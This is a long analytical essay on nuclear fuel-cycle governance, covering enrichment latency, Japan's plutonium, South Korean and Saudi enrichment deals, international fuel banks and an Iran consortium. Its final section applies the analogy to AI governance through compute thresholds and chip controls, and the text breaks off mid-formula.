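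India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article IV of the treaty, which was meant to reward countries for renouncing weapons, recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and tells members to help one another do so. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. American officials have sometimes argued that it therefore gives no specific right to either, while Iran, Brazil and others think it covers every stage of making fuel. The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing plants, and industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan would probably not have joined if it had. Any member may also leave on three months' notice, and the treaty does not oblige it to give up plants it has built itself.

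In the mid-1970s, suppliers started selling technology for the dangerous stages themselves. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with power reactors. American pressure ended both French sales. After the Indian test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Members agree to restrain such sales, but the group's guidelines are not binding. Since the 1970s, the main obstacle to new national plants has been the exporters' policy.

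### What the centrifuge changed

A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To raise the share of uranium-235 to 5%, a plant has to remove about 860 of the 993 atoms of uranium-238. To raise it from 5% to 90%, which is weapons-grade, the plant has to remove only about 130 more. Each of these later atoms takes more effort to remove, but by the standard measure, enriching the uranium to 5% is still about 71% of the work needed to make it weapons-grade.

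Civilian plants are also very large by military standards. A reactor that generates 1,000 MW of electricity needs roughly 120,000 SWU a year, and one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400:

120,000 ÷ 5,400 ≈ 22

An enrichment plant that fuels one reactor could make enough weapons-grade uranium for about 22 bombs a year. The owner would not need to build a much larger plant, but would have to reorganise the existing one first, and inspectors would probably notice.

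When uranium was enriched by gaseous diffusion, few governments could afford a plant, and one was very hard to hide from foreign powers. Centrifuges are small identical machines, so a government can start with a few and add more. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) notes that, unlike the reactors that make plutonium, they can be housed in small secret sites or underground. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, a site that satellites had photographed for decades. The North Koreans said the hall had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, enough to produce about one and a half significant quantities of highly enriched uranium annually.

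Export controls did not stop enrichment technology from spreading. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, and his network later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Fourteen countries now enrich uranium, nine of them nuclear-armed, according to a think tank's count in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

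### Latency and Wohlstetter's warning

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them soon, using lawful facilities and skills. Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, defines it as having many or all of the necessary plants, materials and expertise, but no working weapons. A book chapter, *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, defines it by how quickly a government could build a weapon if it chose to, and describes that question as poorly understood. The two approaches can rank countries differently, since a country with tonnes of plutonium but no weapon designers may need longer than one with a little plutonium and a finished design. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, thinks latency is real but finds the concept slippery.

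In a 1976 essay on how countries could approach the bomb within the rules, Albert Wohlstetter wrote that a country could now come closer to exploding a plutonium bomb, while keeping its promise not to make one, than the United States had been in the spring of 1947. At that time, the United States kept its few bombs in pieces and had hardly anyone trained to assemble them. Three decades later, a government could lawfully stockpile separated plutonium and employ people who knew how to handle it. Krepon (2009), in *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation*, calls the essay prescient.

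### Japan's plutonium

Japan has the largest stock of separated plutonium of any country without nuclear weapons. The weights in the table are from *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The right-hand column shows each weight divided by the IAEA's 8 kg.

| Where the plutonium was at the end of 2025 | Tonnes | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.9 | About 1,240 |
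| France | 12.8 | About 1,600 |
| Britain | 21.7 | About 2,710 |
| Total | 44.4 | About 5,550 |

In March 2026 China's military newspaper warned that Japan's plutonium was enough for about 5,500 warheads, according to The EurAsian Times (2026), a figure it evidently reached by the same division. The figure is misleading because more than three-quarters of the plutonium is in France and Britain, which would be unlikely to ship it to a country making bombs. About a third of the plutonium in Japan consists of isotopes other than plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, so the material is reactor-grade and less attractive for weapons. Still, the amount in Japan is many times what a first weapon takes.

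Japan acquired most of this plutonium by sending used fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing. It had planned to burn the plutonium in fast reactors, which can make more fuel than they consume, but the main one, Monju, leaked sodium in 1995 and hardly ran again. Some ordinary reactors can use the plutonium mixed with uranium, though slowly. They did not start using any more of it in 2025, while 1.3 tonnes arrived from France as fresh fuel, so the stock inside Japan grew by that amount.

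Japan is also building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu. The builders have postponed its completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The deadline is now the end of March 2027, and the local governor expects them to miss that too. Under the schedule in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by fiscal 2030, or 400 significant quantities. A 1% error in inspectors' measurements of that amount would be 32 kg, enough for four weapons. Even in 2025, when Japan separated no plutonium, the measured stock at its reprocessing plants was 3.2 kg less than the recorded amount. The Cabinet Office says such differences can come from measurement errors or from powder and liquid sticking to equipment.

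There is no sign that Japan is making nuclear weapons, and in June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. However, a 1969 foreign ministry planning paper recommended keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons while not making them. This suggests that some officials valued this potential for its own sake, though Japan's failed fast reactors explain the size of its plutonium stock much better.

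### South Korea's request

South Korea runs more than twenty power reactors but has no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant. In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee secretly pursued a bomb, and a reprocessing plant he planned to buy from France would have supplied the plutonium. He gave up the purchase in 1976, after the United States threatened the alliance and South Korea's access to nuclear technology.

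A 2015 agreement between the United States and South Korea allowed South Korea to enrich uranium to below 20% if a joint commission approved, but for the next ten years the United States opposed using that option. President Trump reversed this policy in November 2025. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reports that a joint statement that month combined $350 billion of South Korean investment and lower tariffs with American support for nuclear-powered submarines and a path to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The Arms Control Association adds that South Korea would have to enrich uranium without American enrichment technology.

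*S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that formal negotiations opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026. They have made almost no progress since. South Korea's presidential security office publicly acknowledged that delays in the investment projects were holding up the talks, although neither side had made one part of the deal legally conditional on the other.

South Korean officials want to enrich uranium to secure fuel for their reactors, a reasonable aim for a country that imports nearly all its energy. But North Korea has nuclear weapons, and in recent polls around seven in ten South Koreans have wanted their own country to have them too. An enrichment plant would shorten the time a future government needed to build them.

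### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet and plans to start with two. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents the agreement as the basis of a multibillion-dollar partnership. The agreement should come into force later in December, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), although the Democrats who take control of Congress in January could make it hard to carry out.

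The United States and Saudi Arabia will spend two years studying enrichment in Saudi Arabia. If they then agree in writing, a plant with American technology could enrich uranium to 5%, and to 20% after another study. The Arms Control Association says the United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates had to renounce enrichment and reprocessing to get its own agreement.

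According to press reports, Americans would run the plant as a "black box" and keep Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. Saudi Arabia could still seize the plant, as a host country could have seized one of the Authority's, but the board had planned to put similar plants in rival countries, which an American–Saudi agreement would not do. The Saudi government could also learn something about the technology just from licensing the building. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study went against an American plant, Saudi Arabia could build its own or find another supplier after ten years.

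Saudi Arabia has also refused the Additional Protocol, under which IAEA inspectors could look for undeclared plants. A separate agreement gives inspectors extra access, but only to sites where the Americans and Saudis work together. It would apparently not cover mines and mills that Saudi Arabia ran alone, or let inspectors insist on visiting a suspected secret site. Because centrifuges are easy to hide, these gaps in inspection are a more serious weakness than the 20% limit.

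The commercial case for an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia is weak. Other countries already make enough fuel for the planned reactors, though The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that supporters of nuclear energy expect shortages. The two 1,400 MW reactors would together need about 336,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year, enough to make weapons-grade uranium for about sixty bombs. Supporters of the agreement argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply the technology with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association doubts this. Neither country has done so yet, and both may see reasons to hold back. Russia's state nuclear company, for example, prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of the reactors it builds.

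Four days after the announcement, the Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) used the Saudi terms as a precedent to argue for South Korean enrichment.

### Does latency protect a country?

A country that could build a bomb quickly might deter attackers or give them a reason to strike first. Political scientists have tried to find out which by comparing countries' nuclear plants with their later disputes. Many use a list that Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published in 2015. The documentation for one version, *nl_1.2_df*, describes 253 rows of enrichment and reprocessing facilities from 1939 to 2012. The facilities vary widely, and the first row is a laboratory in Algeria with hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material by remote control. Researchers have to decide whether such a laboratory is enough to give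 a country a latent ability to build weapons.

In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark tested whether latency works as a "virtual deterrent" and a bargaining chip, or instead brings sanctions and preventive attacks. They compared several measures of latency with various military and bargaining outcomes, and found that it "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also predicted that latency was more likely to harm Iran than help it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, which fits the prediction, though one case can't establish a general rule.

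Fuhrmann is more positive. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024), sets out three ways an unarmed country might deter others. It can threaten to build weapons if others harm its interests, threaten to build them after an attack and retaliate later, or leave an enemy unsure whether it already has any. He calls latency a path to security "rife with obstacles", and the book finds that it can strengthen deterrence but also cause conflict and arms races. After the attacks on Iran, he returned to the question in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026).

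Tristan Volpe, a political scientist who co-developed the theory of dual-use technologies, studied how countries use the threat of building a bomb to win concessions. His *Leveraging Latency* (2023) compares Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. He argues that the threat works best when a country is close to producing fissile material. If it has less capacity, other states don't believe the threat, and if it has much more, they don't believe it will keep its promise to stop once it gets the concession.

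If Volpe is right, more latency first helps a country and then hurts it, and a study that averages over all latent countries could miss both effects. This may partly explain why Fuhrmann disagrees with Mehta and Whitlark. Openness may also matter. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) used records of diplomatic events and found that the United States made more cooperative approaches to countries that openly acknowledged their laboratory-scale plants and fewer to countries that hid them.

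The 253 rows in these studies provide less evidence than 253 independent cases would, because only about thirty countries built the plants and a country's position changes little from year to year. Countries with dangerous enemies are also more likely to build such plants, so a later attack on them may result from the old quarrel rather than the plants. Researchers can adjust for known rivalries but not for what leaders privately intended.

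Successful deterrence is also hard to count, because it leaves no attack to record. A list compiled afterwards also includes plants that were secret at the time. Calutrons in Iraq could not have deterred anyone in 1989, because Iraq's enemies did not know about them.

### Why most of these countries stopped short

Roughly thirty countries have had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and ten of them have built nuclear weapons. That most did not is the best argument against giving too much weight to the technical line between safe and dangerous activities. Germany and the Netherlands have enriched uranium for decades without alarming their neighbours, and both have American protection and much trade to lose.

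Brazil and Argentina are even better evidence, because political change reduced the danger there while the plants stayed. Under military governments, each country worked secretly on enrichment and suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After civilians returned to power, the two countries opened their plants to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate. Brazil still enriches uranium.

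Inspection probably also deserves some credit. No country is known to have built its first bomb by secretly taking material from a plant under IAEA inspection. But India used a reactor that the agency did not inspect, and North Korea expelled the inspectors before it reprocessed its fuel. Safeguards work best on governments that want to stay within the treaty, and Wohlstetter worried that some governments might change their minds.

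The record of restraint is therefore good evidence of how often countries with these plants go on to build weapons, but much weaker evidence of how much warning others would get if one did. Restraint can also be conditional. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that Saudi Arabia did not want a nuclear bomb, but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible", which an enrichment plant would allow it to do sooner.

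## Supplying states that give up the dangerous stages

Under the board's plan, the Authority would have leased fuel to countries without enrichment plants. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but the treaty doesn't set up a fuel supplier. Since the 1970s, governments and the IAEA have tried several times to persuade countries to share enrichment and reprocessing plants, or to do without them in return for secure fuel supplies.

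Governments have used three designs to supply states that give up the dangerous stages. In a jointly owned plant, several countries share ownership, staff and technology. In a closed plant, several countries share ownership and the product, but only one knows how the machines work. A fuel reserve holds uranium for countries whose normal supply fails, without changing who owns the plants.

| Design | Examples | Part of the 1946 plan it revives |
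|---|---|---|
| Jointly owned plant | Urenco | International ownership and staff |
| Closed plant | Eurodif, the Angarsk enrichment centre | Fuel for countries that do not control the dangerous technology |
| Fuel reserve | The Angarsk reserve, the IAEA bank in Kazakhstan | The Authority's stockpile |

None of these came with the board's general ban on national plants.

### Regional centres

The first attempts focused mainly on reprocessing. After India's nuclear test in 1974, and with oil prices high, governments expected many countries to start separating plutonium. Between 1975 and 1977 the IAEA studied whether neighbouring countries could share regional fuel-cycle centres. According to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), the study found the idea technically sound but identified likely problems with transferring technology, guarding the material and dealing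 with a host country that obstructed its partners. The board had planned to counter such obstruction by putting similar plants in rival countries, but this was impossible in a region with only one centre.

*Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) recounts that American officials insisted in the 1970s that Iran open its planned reprocessing plant to other countries and invite Pakistan to join. Pakistan would have been a poor partner because it had already started a secret weapons programme. Iran never built the plant, and nobody built a regional centre.

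### Urenco and Eurodif

Two groups of countries were already sharing enrichment by then, mostly for commercial reasons. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands formed Urenco under the Treaty of Almelo, which took effect in 1971. Each could have developed centrifuges for its own power stations, but not at a competitive cost. A plant in West Germany would also have alarmed people, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands.

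A committee of the three governments decides political questions, such as which customers are suitable and who may receive the technology, and leaves the business to the managers. The partners argued about money for years. At first they invested equally in every plant, but later the host country paid two-thirds and then 90%, until they brought all the plants back under single ownership. After a reorganisation in 1993, Urenco designed its plants in Britain, made its centrifuges in the Netherlands and did its research in Germany. A government that left the three-government treaty could keep its existing plant running but would find it hard and expensive to build more, which is a more practical restraint than anything in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

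Eurodif had five partners (France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran) and one diffusion plant, in France. Each partner received enriched uranium in proportion to its investment, but only France knew how to make the porous barriers. The IAEA's experts thought this design had greater potential to limit the spread of weapons, because the other partners learned nothing they could use at home. But those partners had to trust French engineers about whether a new technology would work. They could also end up with uranium they did not need. Italy had signed up for 23% of the output and still had to pay when its nuclear programme slowed down.

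Iran lent France a billion dollars in the 1970s and took a 10% stake in the Eurodif uranium enrichment consortium. After the revolution of 1979 it stopped its payments, cancelled most of its nuclear programme and asked for its money back. The two governments quarrelled until 1991, when France settled the debt. Iran never received any enriched uranium. Its officials have used the case ever since to argue that foreign suppliers cannot be trusted, usually without mentioning that Iran pulled out first.

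### Khan's theft

The standing objection to joint plants, that they can leak technology, also comes from Urenco's experience. In 1972 the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent sixteen days at the Almelo plant translating documents about an advanced German centrifuge into Dutch. His employer moved him to less sensitive work in October 1975 after he aroused suspicion. That December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs, knowing which companies made the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secrets, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons.

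Every partner in a joint plant adds employees and subcontractors, and the plant is only as secure as its most careless partner. The German documents needed translating only because Germany was sharing its designs with the Netherlands. A purely national programme can also leak, as the Manhattan Project did, and better checks on contractors might have stopped Khan. His theft did great damage. Pakistan built its bombs with enriched uranium, and the oldest type of centrifuge in Iran derives from a design Khan took from the Netherlands.

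Urenco has since moved towards the closed design by agreeing to let other countries host plants with its centrifuges without learning how to make them. The United States and France now have such plants, and France's replaced Eurodif's. A host that seized a closed plant would struggle to replace broken machines or build a secret copy.

### The supply committee of the 1980s

In 1980 the IAEA set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply. Its members tried to agree on general principles for nuclear trade and on emergency arrangements for countries whose supplies failed. They stopped in 1987 without agreeing on either. Many countries without nuclear power refused to accept any part of a deal before the rest was settled. A separate group that met from 1978 to 1982 to plan international storage of plutonium also failed.

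The IAEA's experts later blamed these failures mainly on disagreement over what a country should have to promise to take part. The board had a simpler answer, since under its plan every member, including the United States, would eventually have given up the same plants. By the 1980s some countries already had plants and meant to keep them. Countries were also ordering fewer reactors than expected, so the matter no longer seemed urgent.

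### ElBaradei's proposal and the expert group

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, revived the idea in September 2003, a year after the exposure of Iran's plant at Natanz. He suggested that civilian programmes should use highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium only under multilateral control, with assured supplies of fuel in return. In February 2004 President Bush proposed instead that exporters refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have a working plant. Bush's rule would have been quicker to apply, but it would have permanently divided countries into those with plants and those without.

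In June 2004 ElBaradei appointed an expert group chaired by Bruno Pellaud. The group met for four separate weeks and reported in February 2005. It judged each arrangement by how well it would prevent the spread of weapons and secure supplies, and found that the two aims often conflicted. A new joint plant, for example, would let the partners watch one another but might teach them all to enrich uranium.

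The group suggested five approaches:

- long-term commercial contracts with government backing
- supply guarantees involving the IAEA, perhaps with a fuel bank
- voluntary conversion of national plants into multinational ones
- new plants under joint ownership or management
- a more fully multilateral fuel cycle, if nuclear power expanded greatly

It did not recommend a ban on national plants. Its report argued that a ban would change the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept one only if it applied to every country and the nuclear powers took further steps to disarm. Not all the members agreed that shared plants were desirable.

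In return for a supply guarantee, a country would give up enrichment and reprocessing, at least for as long as the supply contract lasted, and accept the Additional Protocol.

### The reserves at Angarsk and in Kazakhstan

Governments, companies and one private organisation put forward about a dozen schemes over the next few years. The United States offered to dilute up to 17 tons of highly enriched uranium for countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing, according to the National Academies. But many countries without such plants suspected the suppliers of forming a cartel and taking away their treaty rights. Yudin reports that suppliers and customers eventually agreed to proceed only with voluntary schemes that did not require anyone to give up national plants. The schemes that governments carried out therefore dropped the original purpose of supplying countries in exchange for giving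 up those plants.

Russia has two schemes at Angarsk, in Siberia. One is an enrichment centre that it founded with Kazakhstan in 2007. Ukraine and Armenia joined later, according to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*. Members get access to enrichment, but Russia keeps the technology to itself. Members remain free to build their own enrichment plants.

The other scheme is a reserve of low-enriched uranium. Russia agreed in March 2010 with the IAEA to set it up, and filled it by the end of that year. An IAEA member may apply for the uranium if it has kept its non-proliferation obligations but cannot buy fuel for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. The IAEA's director general decides on applications, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* (2010). Russia guaranteed in advance that it would issue the export licences. Without that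 promise, a political dispute with Russia could have blocked exports from the reserve, which is meant to protect countries from such disputes.

The IAEA's own bank began with a 2006 offer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, of $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, provided that governments added $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank on 3 December 2010, according to the Arms Control Association (2015), but the bank took nearly nine more years to open. The agency had to choose a site, negotiate with Kazakhstan, build the storage facility, arrange transit through Russia and China, and buy the uranium. The donor figures below come from Nuclear Engineering International, except for Kazakhstan's, which comes from the JAEA, a Japanese government research agency.

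| | Angarsk reserve | IAEA bank, Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| In place since | December 2010 | October 2019 |
| Stock | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Cost | Uranium worth about $250 million in 2010, later over $300 million | About $150 million for purchase, set-up and running costs until 2036 |
| Funders | Russia | NTI $50 million, United States $49.5 million, EU up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, Norway $5 million, Kazakhstan $400,000 and the site |
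| What a recipient pays | Market spot price | Full cost of restocking |
| Known withdrawals | None | None |

For the Kazakh bank, the IAEA requires that:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a power plant
- the country cannot get uranium from the market, another government or anywhere else
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of declared material
- the IAEA's board is not considering any safeguards problem in that country
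- the country has an agreement that covers all its nuclear material

The buyer may use the uranium only as fuel for power reactors, and needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on. These rules resemble the terms of the Authority's leases. They also have a practical purpose, because the uranium is stored as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. If it is already enriched to about 5%, the 90 tonnes come to sixty significant quantities.

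The bank's rules let a country buy from it without accepting the Additional Protocol or giving up enrichment, which were the expert group's two main conditions. An NTI vice-president said only that he hoped the bank would give countries the confidence to decide against an expensive plant of their own.

The company that runs the store said in August 2024 that nobody had ever requested the uranium, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). No request has become public since. An emergency reserve can be useful without being used, but it is hard to name a country that abandoned plans for an enrichment plant because of the bank.

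### What three reloads are worth

The bank's stock is typically enough to fill the core of one standard 1,000 MW reactor, or to reload it three times, according to Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*. Operators usually replace about a third of the fuel every twelve to eighteen months, so each reload takes:

90 ÷ 3 = 30 tonnes

| 1,000 MW reactors in the country | Supply if reloaded every 12 months | Supply if reloaded every 18 months |
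|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 4½ years |
| 4 | 9 months | 13½ months |
| 20 | About 8 weeks | About 12 weeks |

A country with one reactor would have several years to settle a dispute or find another supplier. It would also have little commercial reason to build an enrichment plant. At $110 per SWU, the highest price the expert group quoted in 2005, the 120,000 SWU one reactor needs each year would cost about $13 million. Even at twice that price, the country would save far too little to pay for developing centrifuges and building a small plant.

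A country with twenty reactors would need 2.4 million SWU a year, costing about $264 million at the same price. Building its own plant might then be a reasonable investment, but the bank could supply its reactors for only two or three months. The bank therefore best protects the countries with the weakest commercial case for building a plant. It would have to hold 1,800 tonnes to supply twenty reactors for three years.

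The bank also protects only against a loss of enriched uranium supply. Fuel assemblies have to match the reactor, so the IAEA could not sensibly store finished fuel for every country. A country that bought hexafluoride from the bank would still need a company willing to make it into fuel of the right design, and a route out of Kazakhstan. The IAEA's transit agreements are with Russia and China. The first shipment from France took more than four weeks to arrive, even though nobody was trying to stop it.

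### Why few countries gave up enrichment

Countries value the treaty right even if they have no plans to use it. Governments without nuclear weapons also complain that the nuclear powers have been slow to disarm, and see little reason to accept a second inequality. The reserves avoided this objection because states did not have to give up the right in order to use them.

Distrust of suppliers was harder to overcome. The expert group considered a "virtual" bank, in which suppliers would promise to deliver uranium from their own stocks, but noted that the uranium would be in the countries that wary customers trusted least. The Angarsk centre in Russia has this problem in an extreme form, since Ukraine had joined it before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

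Some governments want the industry itself. They may hope to sell enrichment abroad, save foreign currency, train engineers or gain prestige. A promise of fuel gives them none of these, though a share in a joint plant might provide some. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their efforts because they expected to make money.

The main reason may be that buying fuel was already easy. The expert group described a Finnish power plant that had bought uranium from mines in seven countries within two years, and enrichment from three companies. In 2004 the world's enrichment plants could produce about 50 million separative work units (SWU) a year, while demand was about 38 million. Few governments would give up a right in exchange for insurance against a shortage they did not expect.

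The war in Ukraine has tested this confidence. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with exemptions until the end of 2027, and Russia restricted its exports in return. The market has tightened, and more governments want enrichment at home or in friendly countries. But Ukraine replaced its Russian fuel with fuel from Westinghouse, an American company, and did not need either reserve.

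The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a country giving up the dangerous stages. It did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States, before either reserve existed. The country also contributed to the IAEA's bank, but the American agreement offered it reactors, technology and closer ties with an ally, which are worth much more than a reserve of last resort.

### A regional consortium with Iran

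People have been proposing to share enrichment with Iran for two decades. In 2005 Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture on Russian soil, while Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, invited foreign companies to take part in Iran's programme. In 2007 the Arab Gulf states suggested a shared plant in a neutral country. The idea returned in the spring of 2025, when American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium that might include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They disagreed about where to put the plant. Iran insisted on continuing to enrich at home, and the United States wanted Iranian enrichment to end. They had not agreed when Israel attacked Iran that June.

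A plant inside Iran would more closely resemble Urenco. Foreign staff would see how Iran was running it, and expelling them would be a clear danger signal. But Iran could seize the plant, and if its partners shared the technology, the consortium would teach enrichment to countries that do not yet have it. Keeping Saudi and Emirati staff away from the centrifuges would reduce that risk, though they would then be less able to notice misuse.

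A plant outside Iran would be closer to Eurodif, which Iranian officials remember as a betrayal. It would be safer for everyone else, since Iran could not take it over. But Iran would still know how to build centrifuges, so other governments would need inspections across the whole country to be confident that it had no secret plant, because staff in a shared plant could not provide that confidence.

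The talks in 2026 have been at least as much about the uranium Iran already has. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports that Kazakhstan, which hosts the IAEA's bank, has come up as a possible custodian. In September, sources said Iran had offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party (Harisi, 2026, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*). But the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has said the uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Iran also sent the United States a nuclear proposal through Qatar, but a senior official said Iran would discuss it only after Washington had met seven demands (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*).

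No consortium existed as of December 2026. Moving the uranium to Kazakhstan would be simpler than building a shared plant, and it would lengthen the warning time immediately. It would also require Iran to show inspectors where all the uranium is.

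## Drawing a line between permitted and reserved AI work

Governments can offer or withhold reactor fuel because every reactor needs uranium. An agreement that reserved some AI work for an international body and left the rest to companies and countries would need a similar input, one that AI work requires and that governments could offer or withhold.

### The search for an AI input like uranium

Developers build a large AI model in two steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which takes an enormous amount of computation. In post-training, developers teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant, mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Both steps need advanced chips, data, algorithms and skilled people.

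| Input | Necessary? | Scarce? | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, for large models | Yes, because few companies can make them | In large clusters, yes; in small numbers, hardly |
| Data | Yes | Only partly, since much of it is public | No |
| Algorithms | Yes | Only while they stay secret | No |
| Skilled people | Yes, for now | Fairly | Partly |

AI chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. According to Belfield, the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compared five plans for stopping or restricting AI development and found that every plan needs substantial control over computing power, whether governments track the chips, monitor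 the data centres or limit manufacturing.

Algorithms are much harder to contain because one departing employee can take them to a rival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under security like that at Los Alamos. Skilled people are easier to find than ideas, and Barnett and colleagues list tracking key researchers' locations and employers as a possible measure. Such tracking would be very intrusive, and it would achieve less as AI systems took over more of the research.

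Even chips are a weaker basis for control than uranium was. Ordinary chips can do the same arithmetic as advanced ones, only more slowly, whereas no amount of iron can replace the uranium in a fission bomb. A finished model can also be copied, so a thief would need chips only to run it, not to train it. The number of chips needed for a given result also keeps falling. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train large models across scattered sites.

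### Lines based on training compute

Most existing lines are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). These totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much as 10^25 FLOP.

| Law or proposal | Line | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk", so the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
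| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Transparency duties, most of them only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Draft international agreement, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) | 10²⁴ FLOP, with a tighter limit on post-training | A ban, with monitoring of runs from 10²² FLOP |
| Anthony Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 10²⁰ FLOP per second to run | A ban |

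Only the last two lines would reserve or forbid any work, as the board's did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit where Barnett and his co-authors work, thinks that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also wants to prevent superintelligence, but his cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Belfield estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. MIRI's cap would have banned that training run, while Aguirre's would have allowed one fifty times as large.

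One advantage of a compute line is that developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before they start it. Belfield writes that regulators would prefer to go by what a model can do, but that people often discover this only after training or even release. The line also spares small developers, since only a few companies can afford the largest runs.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and so fell below the line. He said many recent gains had come from better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that reliance on the 10²⁶ line had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

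Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a line of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, the same figure as in the EU's law. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes its training is more efficient. His account is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a problem whose solution would bring more of its own models under regulation. But his account does not mean that the strongest models all fall below 10²⁶. Replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than that.

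### How fast a fixed line decays

Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every *h* months. If a capability takes C operations today, then after *t* months it takes:

C × 2^(−t/h)

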